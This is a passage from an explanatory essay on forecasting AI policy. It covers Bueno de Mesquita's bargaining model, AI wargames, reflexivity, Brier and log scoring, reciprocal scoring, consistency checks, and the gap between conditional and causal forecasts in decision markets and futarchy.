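The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita forecasts policy decisions with a computer model of bargaining. An analyst first asks experts to identify the actors with a stake in the decision. The experts then estimate each actor's preferred outcome on a numerical scale, its influence, and how much it cares about the issue (its "salience"). The model simulates rounds of bargaining in which actors decide whether challenging one another is worthwhile and weaker actors may give ground. The forecast is the position at which the bargaining settles.

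A simplified version shows how the inputs work. Suppose the issue is how strict a federal licensing rule for AI models will be, from 0 (no rule) to 100 (a licence for every release):

| Actor | Preferred outcome | Influence | Salience | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House | 10 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| AI companies | 40 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Safety campaigners | 90 | 30 | 100% | 30 |

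The weight is influence multiplied by salience. A simple first forecast is the weighted median, the point on the scale with no more than half of the total weight on either side. The weights add up to 140, and the median is the AI companies' position of 40. If the White House's salience rises, the median stays at 40 until that salience passes 90%, then drops to 10. Two experts who agree about what everybody wants would therefore forecast 10 and 40 if one put the White House's salience at 95% and the other put it at 85%.

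The full model is more complicated. In an article published by the Hoover Institution, one supporter, the former senior CIA analyst Stanley Feder, says the agency tested it on scores of issues before the events happened and found it accurate about 90% of the time. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) defends game-theoretic forecasting more generally. He writes that he used a different model, based on the costs and expected rewards of revolt, to make a prediction about Egypt without detailed knowledge of its history or culture.

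The CIA's test had a clear advantage over Green's because nobody could have adjusted the questions to fit the outcomes. But the 90% accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as accurate and how often the agency's own analysts were right on the same issues. If the obvious outcome happened in 88% of cases, always predicting it would have been almost as accurate as using the model.

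Outsiders have also had trouble checking the model. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith tried to reconstruct it from his publications because they found no clear, complete description in the open literature. They reproduced some of his published results, which suggests that their reconstruction was sound, but they raised concerns about how sensitive the model is to its inputs and whether the bargaining always settles.

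The 90% is consistent with the 31% for Green's game theorists because the CIA tested a particular model with inputs from specialists, while Green tested what game theorists predicted after reading a short description. A fair comparison would give the bargaining model and a set of role-plays the same unresolved disputes and the same time to prepare.

### Wargames about AI

Wargames are usually longer than Green's role-plays and give the players less control over what happens. Teams represent governments, companies or armed forces and choose their actions in turns. Between turns, a control team decides what those actions achieved and introduces new events, such as a cyberattack or a leaked model. The players then discuss what they did and why.

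Intelligence Rising is an exercise of this kind about competition to build advanced AI. Participants play governments and technology companies and decide what to research and which policies to pursue as AI systems become more capable. It is mainly meant to let participants explore possible futures and practise making decisions about them.

Advocates of these games usually argue that they produce complications an analyst would miss. Green quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1961 that no straightforward analysis could map all the routes and outcomes hidden in such a problem. But players can dismiss what they learn. Before New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at Contact Energy role-played the managers of the new companies. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs about how the market would behave. One of the company's managers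 later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened.

When the same game is run many times, the share of runs that end in a treaty or a war depends on where the game starts. Designers usually start with a crisis because a quiet year would be dull to play, so that share should not be treated as the overall probability of the outcome. Suppose 8 out of 20 games that begin with the theft of a powerful AI model end in a military attack. Even if the players behave exactly like real leaders, the 40% applies only to worlds in which a theft happens. If the chance of a theft is 10%, and the chance of an attack without one is 1%, the overall probability of an attack is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 4.9%.

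Players in a game probably don't behave exactly like real leaders. A bad move won't lose them an election or a city, so bold moves are less risky. The results also depend on the control team's assumptions. If its rules make cyberattacks succeed easily, more teams will try them, and the number of attacks will partly reflect the rules.

Replacing the human players with language models makes it practical to play a thousand games, which removes most of the statistical noise. But the games would measure how often the model escalates under its instructions, and a forecaster could easily mistake that precise estimate for an accurate estimate of how often American or Chinese officials would escalate.

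Green's role-plays also produced frequencies, but he could compare them with the outcomes of the real disputes. AI games have no similar record, so forecasters should use them mainly to find possibilities they had overlooked. Governments can still use a game to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that defence planners develop responses to plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

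### When the actors read the forecast

Consider two AI labs deciding at the same time whether to pause. Each gains one unit if both pause, loses one unit if it pauses alone, and gets nothing if it carries on. If a lab believes there is a probability q that its rival will pause, its expected gain from pausing is:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This is positive when q is above 50%, so a lab wants to pause only if it thinks its rival probably will. Suppose investors sometimes prevent a pause, so a lab that wants to pause does so 80% of the time. Suppose also that a lab that doesn't want to pause still pauses 10% of the time, perhaps because a safety test goes badly.

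If each lab gives the other a 10% chance of pausing, neither wants to pause, but something may interfere with their plans, so each still has a 10% chance of pausing and their beliefs are correct. If each gives the other an 80% chance, both want to pause and each has an 80% chance of doing so, so their beliefs are again correct. The labs, their incentives and the technology are the same in both cases. If interference with one lab's plans is independent of interference with the other's, the chance that both pause is 1% in the first case and 64% in the second.

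An outside forecaster has to work out which situation the labs are in. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that they expect each other to pause, her forecast for either lab is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%, or 31%. Her forecast that both will pause is 0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 1%, or about 20%. Because the two decisions depend on a shared set of expectations, multiplying 31% by 31% would give too low a forecast, less than 10%.

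Suppose she publishes the 31% and both labs believe it. Neither lab wants to pause any more, so the true probability falls to 10%. Her forecast was reasonable before publication, but publishing it made it too high. If she had published 60%, the true probability would have risen to 80%. In this example, 10% and 80% are the only forecasts that would still be correct after publication.

Researchers call it reflexivity when a forecast changes the likelihood of the event it predicts. An influential forecaster who thinks a pause would be good for the world could publish a probability of 80% to help bring it about. If the pause then happened, her forecast would look like skill. A company that wanted its rival to pause would also have a reason to publish a high probability. This is one reason to prefer forecasts from organisations with no stake in the outcome.

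Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a serious AI-enabled cyberattack has a 20% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and the government acts whenever the published forecast is at least 10%. Any published forecast of 10% or more then results in a 5% chance of an attack, and any lower forecast results in a 20% chance, so no published forecast can be correct.

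These examples exaggerate the problem, because real executives and officials have other information and won't simply adopt a published number. The 1% crowd forecast for federal AI legislation in 2025 probably didn't change anyone's vote in Congress. The effect is more plausible for prominent forecasts about AI progress. Sarma and colleagues list reflexivity as a limitation of current methods, and say that models which forecast AI progress from computing power increasingly influence expectations and investment. A forecast of rapid progress could attract investment that speeds up progress.

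A forecaster who only wants to test her accuracy can keep her forecast sealed until the question resolves, but a government that has to decide now can't use a sealed forecast. For the cyberattack, she could instead publish two probabilities, 20% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. Both would stay correct whatever the government did, but she would need to know how the action would affect the risk of an attack.

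## How is a forecast scored?

Nobody can check both of those cyberattack forecasts, because the government will either act or do nothing. To check one, the forecaster needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

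Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Organisers judge forecasters by their average score over many questions.

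Scoring forecasts by the plain difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would reward people for misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. If she reports 0%, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.30, so she does better by claiming to be certain that the event won't happen.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score. If she believes q and reports p, then:

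expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report has no effect on the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, which is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score, and lower scores are worse. This rule is proper too, because q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) is highest when p equals q.

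A proper scoring rule only guarantees honesty from people who want the best expected score. If the five best forecasters out of 400 win prizes, someone who agrees with the crowd on everything will rarely be among them. She may have a better chance of a prize if she pushes some forecasts closer to 0% or 100% than she believes is right.

The two rules differ most for rare events. Here are the scores for forecasts of 2% and 9%:

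| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.0081 | −2.41 | −0.09 |

A Brier score can't go above 1, so lowering an already low forecast adds little to the penalty if the event happens. A forecast of 2% then scores 0.960, and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998. The log score, where lower is worse, drops from −3.91 to −6.91 for the same two forecasts. Each halving of the probability lowers it by another 0.69, however low the forecast already is.

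The choice between the Brier score and the log score affects which mistakes look serious. Suppose one analyst says 55% when the true probability is 50%, and another says 0.1% when the true probability is 2%. On the Brier score, the first mistake adds 0.0025 to the average penalty and the second adds 0.0004, so the first looks about seven times worse. On the log score, they add 0.005 and 0.041, so the second looks about eight times worse. For an agency deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe, understating the risk by a factor of 20 is probably the bigger problem, which favours the log score.

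The drawback is that a forecast of 0% gets a score of minus infinity if the event happens, so one typing error can outweigh years of good forecasts. Organisers can prevent this by treating every forecast below, say, 0.1% as 0.1%, but then they can't distinguish a forecaster who believes 0.1% from one who believes 0.001%.

### What an average Brier score contains

As Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, point out, nobody ever observes the true probability of an event. But an organiser can group together all the forecasts with the same stated probability and see how often the events in each group happened. The average Brier score then splits into three parts:

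Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each group and the frequency of the event in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. (Forecasters also use "resolution" to mean deciding how a question turned out.) Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and it depends only on the questions.

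Suppose someone forecasts whether 100 AI bills will get out of committee. She gives 50 of them a 10% chance, and 5 get out. She gives the other 50 a 70% chance, and 25 get out. The overall frequency is 30%, so:

calibration error = ½ × (0.10 − 0.10)² + ½ × (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.02

resolution = ½ × (0.10 − 0.30)² + ½ × (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04

uncertainty = 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

Her Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.21, or 0.19.

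A colleague who gives every bill a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them pass, but his Brier score is still 0.21 because he doesn't distinguish the bills likely to pass from the rest. *Probability Contracts* (2026) notes that this kind of error, known as grouping loss, can remain even after calibration. It is harder to fix than miscalibration. A forecaster whose 70% predictions come true half the time can improve by adjusting her numbers, but he would have to learn more about the bills.

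### Comparing forecasters

A Brier score of 0.19 means little until one knows what an easy method would have scored on the same questions. Skill measures the improvement over such a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

If the baseline is 30% for every bill, the forecaster above has a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.21, or about 10%.

The choice of baseline can make the same record look strong or weak. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025, many of them on regulation, government policy and diplomacy. About 29% of the events happened. Giving every question 29% would have scored about 0.207, and giving every question 50% would have scored 0.25:

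| Model | Brier score | Skill against 29% | Skill against 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 13% | 28% |

The 29% baseline is fairer because a forecaster could have guessed something close to it without studying the questions: about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus also resolve "yes". The crowd is a tougher baseline. The forecasting platform GJ Open ranks people by how much more accurate they were than everyone else, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

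Scores on different sets of questions can't be compared, because some questions are much easier than others. The forecaster who gave 5% to a federal AI law in 2025 scored 0.0025, which would be extraordinary as an average but was easy to achieve on that question. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 language models about next-day stock returns, and the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. These are all worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.179, but that doesn't mean Flash is a better forecaster than all 15, because daily stock returns are very hard to predict.

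Even within one test, the average score depends on the mix of questions. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from regularly updated datasets. Yuan and colleagues used 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions, so a simple average would mostly have measured performance on the dataset questions. They followed the benchmark's practice of scoring the two groups separately and giving each equal weight.

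Forecasters also need to answer at the same time, since a forecast made the day before a vote should beat one made six months earlier. Bosse and colleagues gathered their evidence over one week in October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came out later, so they gave it the research that GPT-5 had already collected.

### Why small probabilities are hard to test

Suppose the true rate of some event is 2%. Alice always says 2% and Ben always says 1%. When the event happens, Alice's Brier score is better by 0.9801 − 0.9604, or 0.0197. When it doesn't, Ben's is better by 0.0004 − 0.0001, or 0.0003. Alice's average advantage per question is:

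0.02 × 0.0197 − 0.98 × 0.0003 = 0.0001

This is tiny compared with the luck involved. The two possible results are 0.02 apart, so the standard deviation of her advantage is 0.02 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.0028 per question. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.0028/√n. For her advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck:

0.0001 = 2 × 0.0028/√n, so √n = 56 and n = 3,136

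Even with about 3,100 questions, her measured lead would be less than two standard errors about half the time. Switching to the log score only reduces the number of questions to about 2,500.

Using the Brier score to distinguish a forecaster who gives the true rate q from one who is off by d takes n = 16q(1 − q)/d² questions. If the true rate is 20%, it takes 256 questions to show that someone who says 20% is better than someone who says 10%. Saying 1% when the true rate is 2% is also an error of a factor of two, but it takes about 12 times as many questions to detect.

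The benchmark GPS-Bench lists only 48 real AI governance decisions over three years, and at that pace it would take 196 years to reach 3,136. The decisions also aren't independent. One change of White House policy could settle a dozen questions at once, which would then provide little more information than a single question.

Mistakes in judging outcomes also distort scores. When a human expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' automated rulings, one question marked "yes" should have been "no", and one marked "no" should have been "yes". Errors at this rate hardly matter for 50% forecasts. But if 1% of the events that didn't happen are recorded as having happened, an event with a true rate of 2% will appear to happen about 3% of the time, and a forecaster who says 3% will score better than Alice.

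Testing forecasts of the smallest probabilities is impractical. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. Showing that 0.08% is a better forecast than 0.04% would take about 80,000 independent trials. People often rely instead on a forecaster's record on ordinary questions. This is reasonable, but good calibration at 20% is weak evidence of good calibration at 0.1%, because the forecaster may never have had the feedback to learn the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

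### When the condition never happens

Organisers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. Otherwise the question is void. If the government acts, they can score the forecast of a 5% chance of a cyberattack if it acts, but not the forecast of a 20% chance if it doesn't. Similarly, if AI progress is slow, LEAP's organisers won't be able to score its forecasts of catastrophe under rapid progress.

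Void questions don't make dishonesty pay. If the condition has probability c, the forecaster's expected penalty from that question is c times what it would be if the condition were certain. Multiplying every possible penalty by c doesn't change which report has the smallest. (This assumes that the forecasts don't influence whether the condition occurs, which is a problem for decision markets.)

But the incentive to work hard does shrink when a condition is unlikely. If the condition has a 5% chance, better research on that branch has only a twentieth of its normal expected effect on her score. Testing forecasters also takes longer. If each condition has a 10% chance, the comparison between Alice and Ben would need about 31,000 conditional questions to produce 3,100 results.

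Even when one branch is scored, the other is void, so nobody can score the difference between them, which is usually what a policymaker wants to know.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasts about 2100 have a similar problem, since few of today's forecasters will be around to collect a prize. Reciprocal scoring uses a target that is available now. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close she comes to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose when they need to match each other without communicating. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the best guess about the truth is the natural answer to give.

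*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on ten questions that could be checked within weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. 1,284 online participants were randomly assigned to three groups. In one, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people chosen at random would each win $100.

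The researchers measured squared errors on a scale where zero was the control group's average and lower was better. The median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The 17 superforecasters did much better, at −0.87. On a second measure, which scored each person's whole range of estimates instead of only the middle one, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 versus −0.61).

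On short-term questions with plenty of public data, predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked almost as well as predicting the outcome. But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on what happened, so anyone trying to match them had good reason to think they were trying to be accurate. On a question about 2100, neither group would be competing for prizes that depend on the outcome, and the experiment can't show whether the method works without them.

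The usual objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement even when the agreed answer is wrong. Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk with three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these answers would be stable, because nobody gains by changing her answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the other two have to do it as well to match her answer.

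This reply assumes that everyone who does the serious work reaches the same answer. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, reach a similar conclusion about self-resolving markets, which pay traders without waiting for an outcome. These markets give traders an incentive to report truthfully only if the traders share a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had the same evidence. A common prior is doubtful for AI risk, where experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed widely after months of debate.

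A forecaster may also know something that the other group doesn't, or think that the group is biased. She then scores better by reporting what she expects the group to say than what she believes. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Larger teams are thus more likely to find obscure facts, but they don't fix a bias that all their members share.

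In the second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 possible policies. The teams worked separately, and their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. That shows the rankings weren't just noise, but both teams had access to the same epidemiological models and news, so they could also have made the same mistakes. The teams also forecast total US COVID-19 deaths in 2020, which could later be checked. Their median forecast was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000.

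Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated that the average difference was only 15%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using intersubjective measures, which score people against other people's judgements, to assess the quality of questions and explanations as well as forecasts. Reciprocal scoring, one such measure, seems a decent way to get people to work hard on a question that nobody can score against an outcome. But if two groups agreed that the risk of an AI catastrophe was 1%, their agreement would be weak evidence that 1% was right.

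### The LEAP question that wasn't a probability

LEAP has used an intersubjective question too, and its organisers initially misreported the result. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. This differs from reciprocal scoring because the people choosing in 2030 will have seen the outcome. The organisers used this format so that they could score the question even if people still disagree in 2030 about which description came true.

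The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would call progress rapid. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report wrongly presented this predicted share of votes as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could also have answered 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid.

A forecaster's probability for an outcome can differ from the share of panellists she expects to choose it, even if she has a lot of faith in the panel. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%. The organisers were using squared error, so answering 30% gives her the best expected score.

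Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute quickly corrected the report. The institute now describes the 23% as the average expert's forecast of the share of LEAP panellists who will choose the rapid scenario. But the correction doesn't change the answers of people who misread the question. One superforecaster said he had misread it, and he probably wasn't alone, given that the descriptions ran to several pages. The 23% may therefore mix predicted votes with personal probabilities. A better survey would ask for both and score only the prediction about the panel.

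### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks need no outcome at all. They test whether one person's forecasts obey the rules of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such rules, including these four:

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that a licensing law passes, 50% that it doesn't |
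| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 40% for a release ban by 2028, 30% for one by 2030 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B\|A) = P(A and B) | 50% that the House passes a bill, 40% that the Senate passes it if the House does, 30% that both pass it |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A\|B)P(B) + P(A\|not B)P(not B) | 5% risk of an attack if the government acts, 20% if it doesn't, 30% overall |

Someone who breaks these rules would lose money to a careful bettor. In the second row, the bettor could buy a contract for 30 cents that pays $1 if a ban happens by 2030, and sell one for 40 cents that pays $1 if it happens by 2028. The bettor keeps at least 10 cents whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and the size of the guaranteed profit is a measure of how inconsistent the forecasts are.

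Inconsistent forecasts also always score worse than they need to. If a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, her two Brier scores add up to 0.52 whether or not the event happens. Changing both forecasts to 50% would lower the total to 0.50.

Among language models, more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by consistency and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.92 for the conditional check, but the correlation for the negation check was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. They acknowledge that part of the relationship may exist just because better models are better at both.

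How consistent a model appears depends on the test. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on simple checks of the outcomes within a single event. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session and found that inconsistency grew when they added questions linking different stocks or days. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold.

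Consistent forecasts can still be useless, which is the main limit of these checks. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and expected evidence checks. Two forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and 50% can both pass all ten checks if each one's other forecasts are consistent with that estimate.

Forcing forecasts to be consistent can make the most important one worse. Suppose a model gives 60% to a law passing and 60% to it failing, and the law passes. Moving both forecasts to 50% improves the total score, but the score for the forecast that the law would pass worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

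Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a small language model to read the reasoning behind a set of related forecasts before reconciling the forecasts. This improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. A language model without that training removed all the inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from their method, the improvement fell to 2.7%, which suggests most of the gain came from weighing the evidence again.

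## When does a conditional forecast show what a policy would cause?

In September 2026 an employee of FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 about a pause on training frontier AI. He wanted the probability of an AI-caused disaster with more than $1 billion in damages, first if the US legislated a pause before the end of the year, and then if it didn't. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports answers of 62% with a pause and 8% without one.

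Opus 5 gave the pause law a 1.5% chance of passing, reasoning that a Republican Congress and an administration keen on AI would pass one only after something terrible. It wrote that a world with a pause is "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and the shock would also explain the damage. Both disaster forecasts are reasonable answers to the question, but a legislator who used them to decide how to vote could easily conclude, wrongly, that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times more likely.

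### The same pause, forecast two ways

The 62% is a conditional forecast, P(Y|X), and the legislator needs a causal one, P(Y|do X). A constructed case shows how far apart they can be. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shock, such as a frightening AI accident, and that everything else depends on whether it happens:

| | Shock | No shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this happening | 2% | 98% |
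| Chance that Congress then passes a pause | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance of serious harm with a pause | 60% | 4% |
| Chance of serious harm without a pause | 80% | 6% |

The pause reduces harm in both columns. In 10,000 worlds that fit the table, a shock hits 200, and a pause occurs in 100 of those. A pause also occurs in 49 of the 9,800 worlds without a shock. That makes 149 worlds with a pause, about two-thirds of which had a shock. Harm follows in 60 of the 100 worlds with both a shock and a pause, and in about 2 of the 49 with a pause but no shock, so the forecast of harm conditional on a pause is 62/149, or about 42%.

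Of the 9,851 worlds without a pause, only 100 have had a shock. Harm follows in 80 of those 100 and in 585 of the other 9,751, so the conditional forecast of harm given no pause is 665/9,851, or 6.8%.

For the causal forecast, imagine that somebody imposes a pause in all 10,000 worlds, then imagine that somebody prevents one in all of them. The chance of a shock is 2% either way:

P(harm | do pause) = 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 4% = 5.1%

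P(harm | do no pause) = 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 6% = 7.5%

The pause cuts the risk by about a third, yet the conditional forecasts make it look six times more dangerous than doing nothing.

A senator who already knows whether there has been a shock can ignore both pairs of forecasts and read the matching column of the table.

### Confounding, reverse causation and timing

The shock is an obvious confounder, but others are much harder to spot. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses a market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The price was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. The obvious explanation is that NATO and Russian planes might clash, but declaring a no-fly zone might also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and such leaders might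 send tanks too. Either explanation could produce those prices, though Dynomight considered the first probably right.

In reverse causation, the outcome brings about the condition. If an AI system caused $2 billion of damage in October, Congress might pass a pause in December because of it. Question writers can exclude this by counting only damage that happens after the decision. Dynomight's example is a bet on a company's share price two years from now, conditional on its board firing the chief executive within the next month. This timing doesn't remove confounders, however. If a new owner hates the chief executive and plans to ruin the company, the firing would be a sign of that plan.

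Timing can also distort a forecast, because decision-makers may learn something before they act. Suppose that in April there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing serious harm after release, and a safe one has a 1% chance. The risk from releasing the model immediately is therefore 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1%, or 6.7%. But the lab plans to test it in May and release it in June only if it passes. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, the probability of harm given a June release is 1.8%. An official who took 1.8% as the risk of releasing the model in April would understate that risk by a factor of almost four.

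A deadline makes the forecast for "no pause" harder to interpret. If Congress hasn't passed a pause by 31 December, it might still pass one in January, so that forecast partly describes worlds in which the pause came a few weeks late.

### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system that would use conditional prediction markets to make policy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if market prices implied higher welfare with it than without it. Futarchy is an ambitious use of a decision market, a set of conditional prediction markets whose prices someone uses to choose an action.

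Hanson's *Conditional Markets* explains the mechanism with a decision about moving troops. For $1, a bank issues four contracts, one for each combination of war or no war and troops moving or staying. Exactly one will pay $1, so the bank takes no risk. Dividing the price of "war and troops move" by the price of "troops move" gives the probability of war if the troops move. In the constructed case above, "harm and pause" would cost 0.62 cents and "pause" 1.49 cents, which gives 42%.

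Dynomight objects that even a market with no manipulation and plenty of traders produces conditional probabilities rather than estimates of what a policy would cause, so a government that follows the prices would reject a pause that works.

An earlier post by Anders_H, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, shows that this can happen even when every trader knows the policy has no effect. Its example is a market on whether North Korea will attack the US with a nuclear weapon, conditional on who wins the 2016 presidential election. There are seven equally likely states of the world. Hillary Clinton wins in three and Jeb Bush wins in four, and an attack occurs in one state in each group. The market therefore prices an attack at 33% if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush wins.

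By assumption, though, the winner doesn't affect whether there is an attack. If somebody installed either candidate in all seven states, there would be an attack in two of them, or 29%. The prices differ because Kim Jong-un is more likely to be in power in the states where Clinton wins, and there are no attacks in the states where he has been overthrown.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson acknowledges that decision-makers want to know what each choice would cause, while decision markets estimate outcomes conditional on each choice. He thinks this problem is manageable, and in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he suggests letting people with inside information trade, announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, or using prices conditional on a random decision.

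The first two suggestions would help. If traders knew just before the vote whether there had been a shock, the prices would come from a single column of the table, and the pause would look beneficial. But governments would have to let officials bet on the consequences of their own decisions, which voters may not like. Officials who need months to draft a law would also have little use for prices that become reliable only just before a decision.

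### What if the market makes the decision?

Officials could also promise in advance to follow the market prices. A shock or an official's temperament could then affect the decision only through those prices. Anders_H thought this would solve the problem, at least in theory.

Even if the market price alone decides whether a policy is adopted, a conditional forecast may not show what the policy would cause, because prices depend on what traders know about the world. Dynomight considers a market in which bets count only if the final price is above 25%. Suppose the price is 30%, but a trader thinks the true probability is 20%. If she bets against the event and is right, the other traders will probably come to agree with her, the price will fall below 25%, and she will only get her money back. If she is wrong, the price will probably stay above 25% and her bet will count. She therefore has little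 reason to bet, so the price stays too high.

This problem should shrink as the market approaches its close. A trader whose own order would push the price across the threshold can't take the crossing as a sign that other people know better, so she must rely on her own estimate of the policy's effect. If the final prices include everything the traders know, they learn nothing new from approval, and the conditional and causal forecasts are the same. A thinly traded market in an untried AI policy is unlikely to meet that condition.

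A mistaken belief can also survive because nobody tests it. Suppose traders assume that a pause would only be chosen if somebody had inside knowledge of a shock. They put the risk of harm at 60% with a pause and 7.5% without one, so the pause does not go ahead. Bets on the pause branch are refunded, so nobody loses money by being wrong. A rich trader who knew that a pause would lower the risk to 5.1% could profit by selling from 60% until the price fell below 7.5%. But if she ran out of money before then, the pause would still not go ahead.

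Traders may also have a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who has to hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B, the bets on A are void, and she earns nothing. If she pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and she gets paid for correcting A's forecast.

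She loses no money by lying, since nobody will ever see how B would have done. If the market pays $10,000 times the improvement in the Brier score, she expects to earn (0.7 − 0.6)² × $10,000, or $100, by getting the manager to hire the worse developer.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Their result covers markets with several experts. A decision-maker with only one expert can prevent it by paying her a share of the profits.

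### Choosing at random

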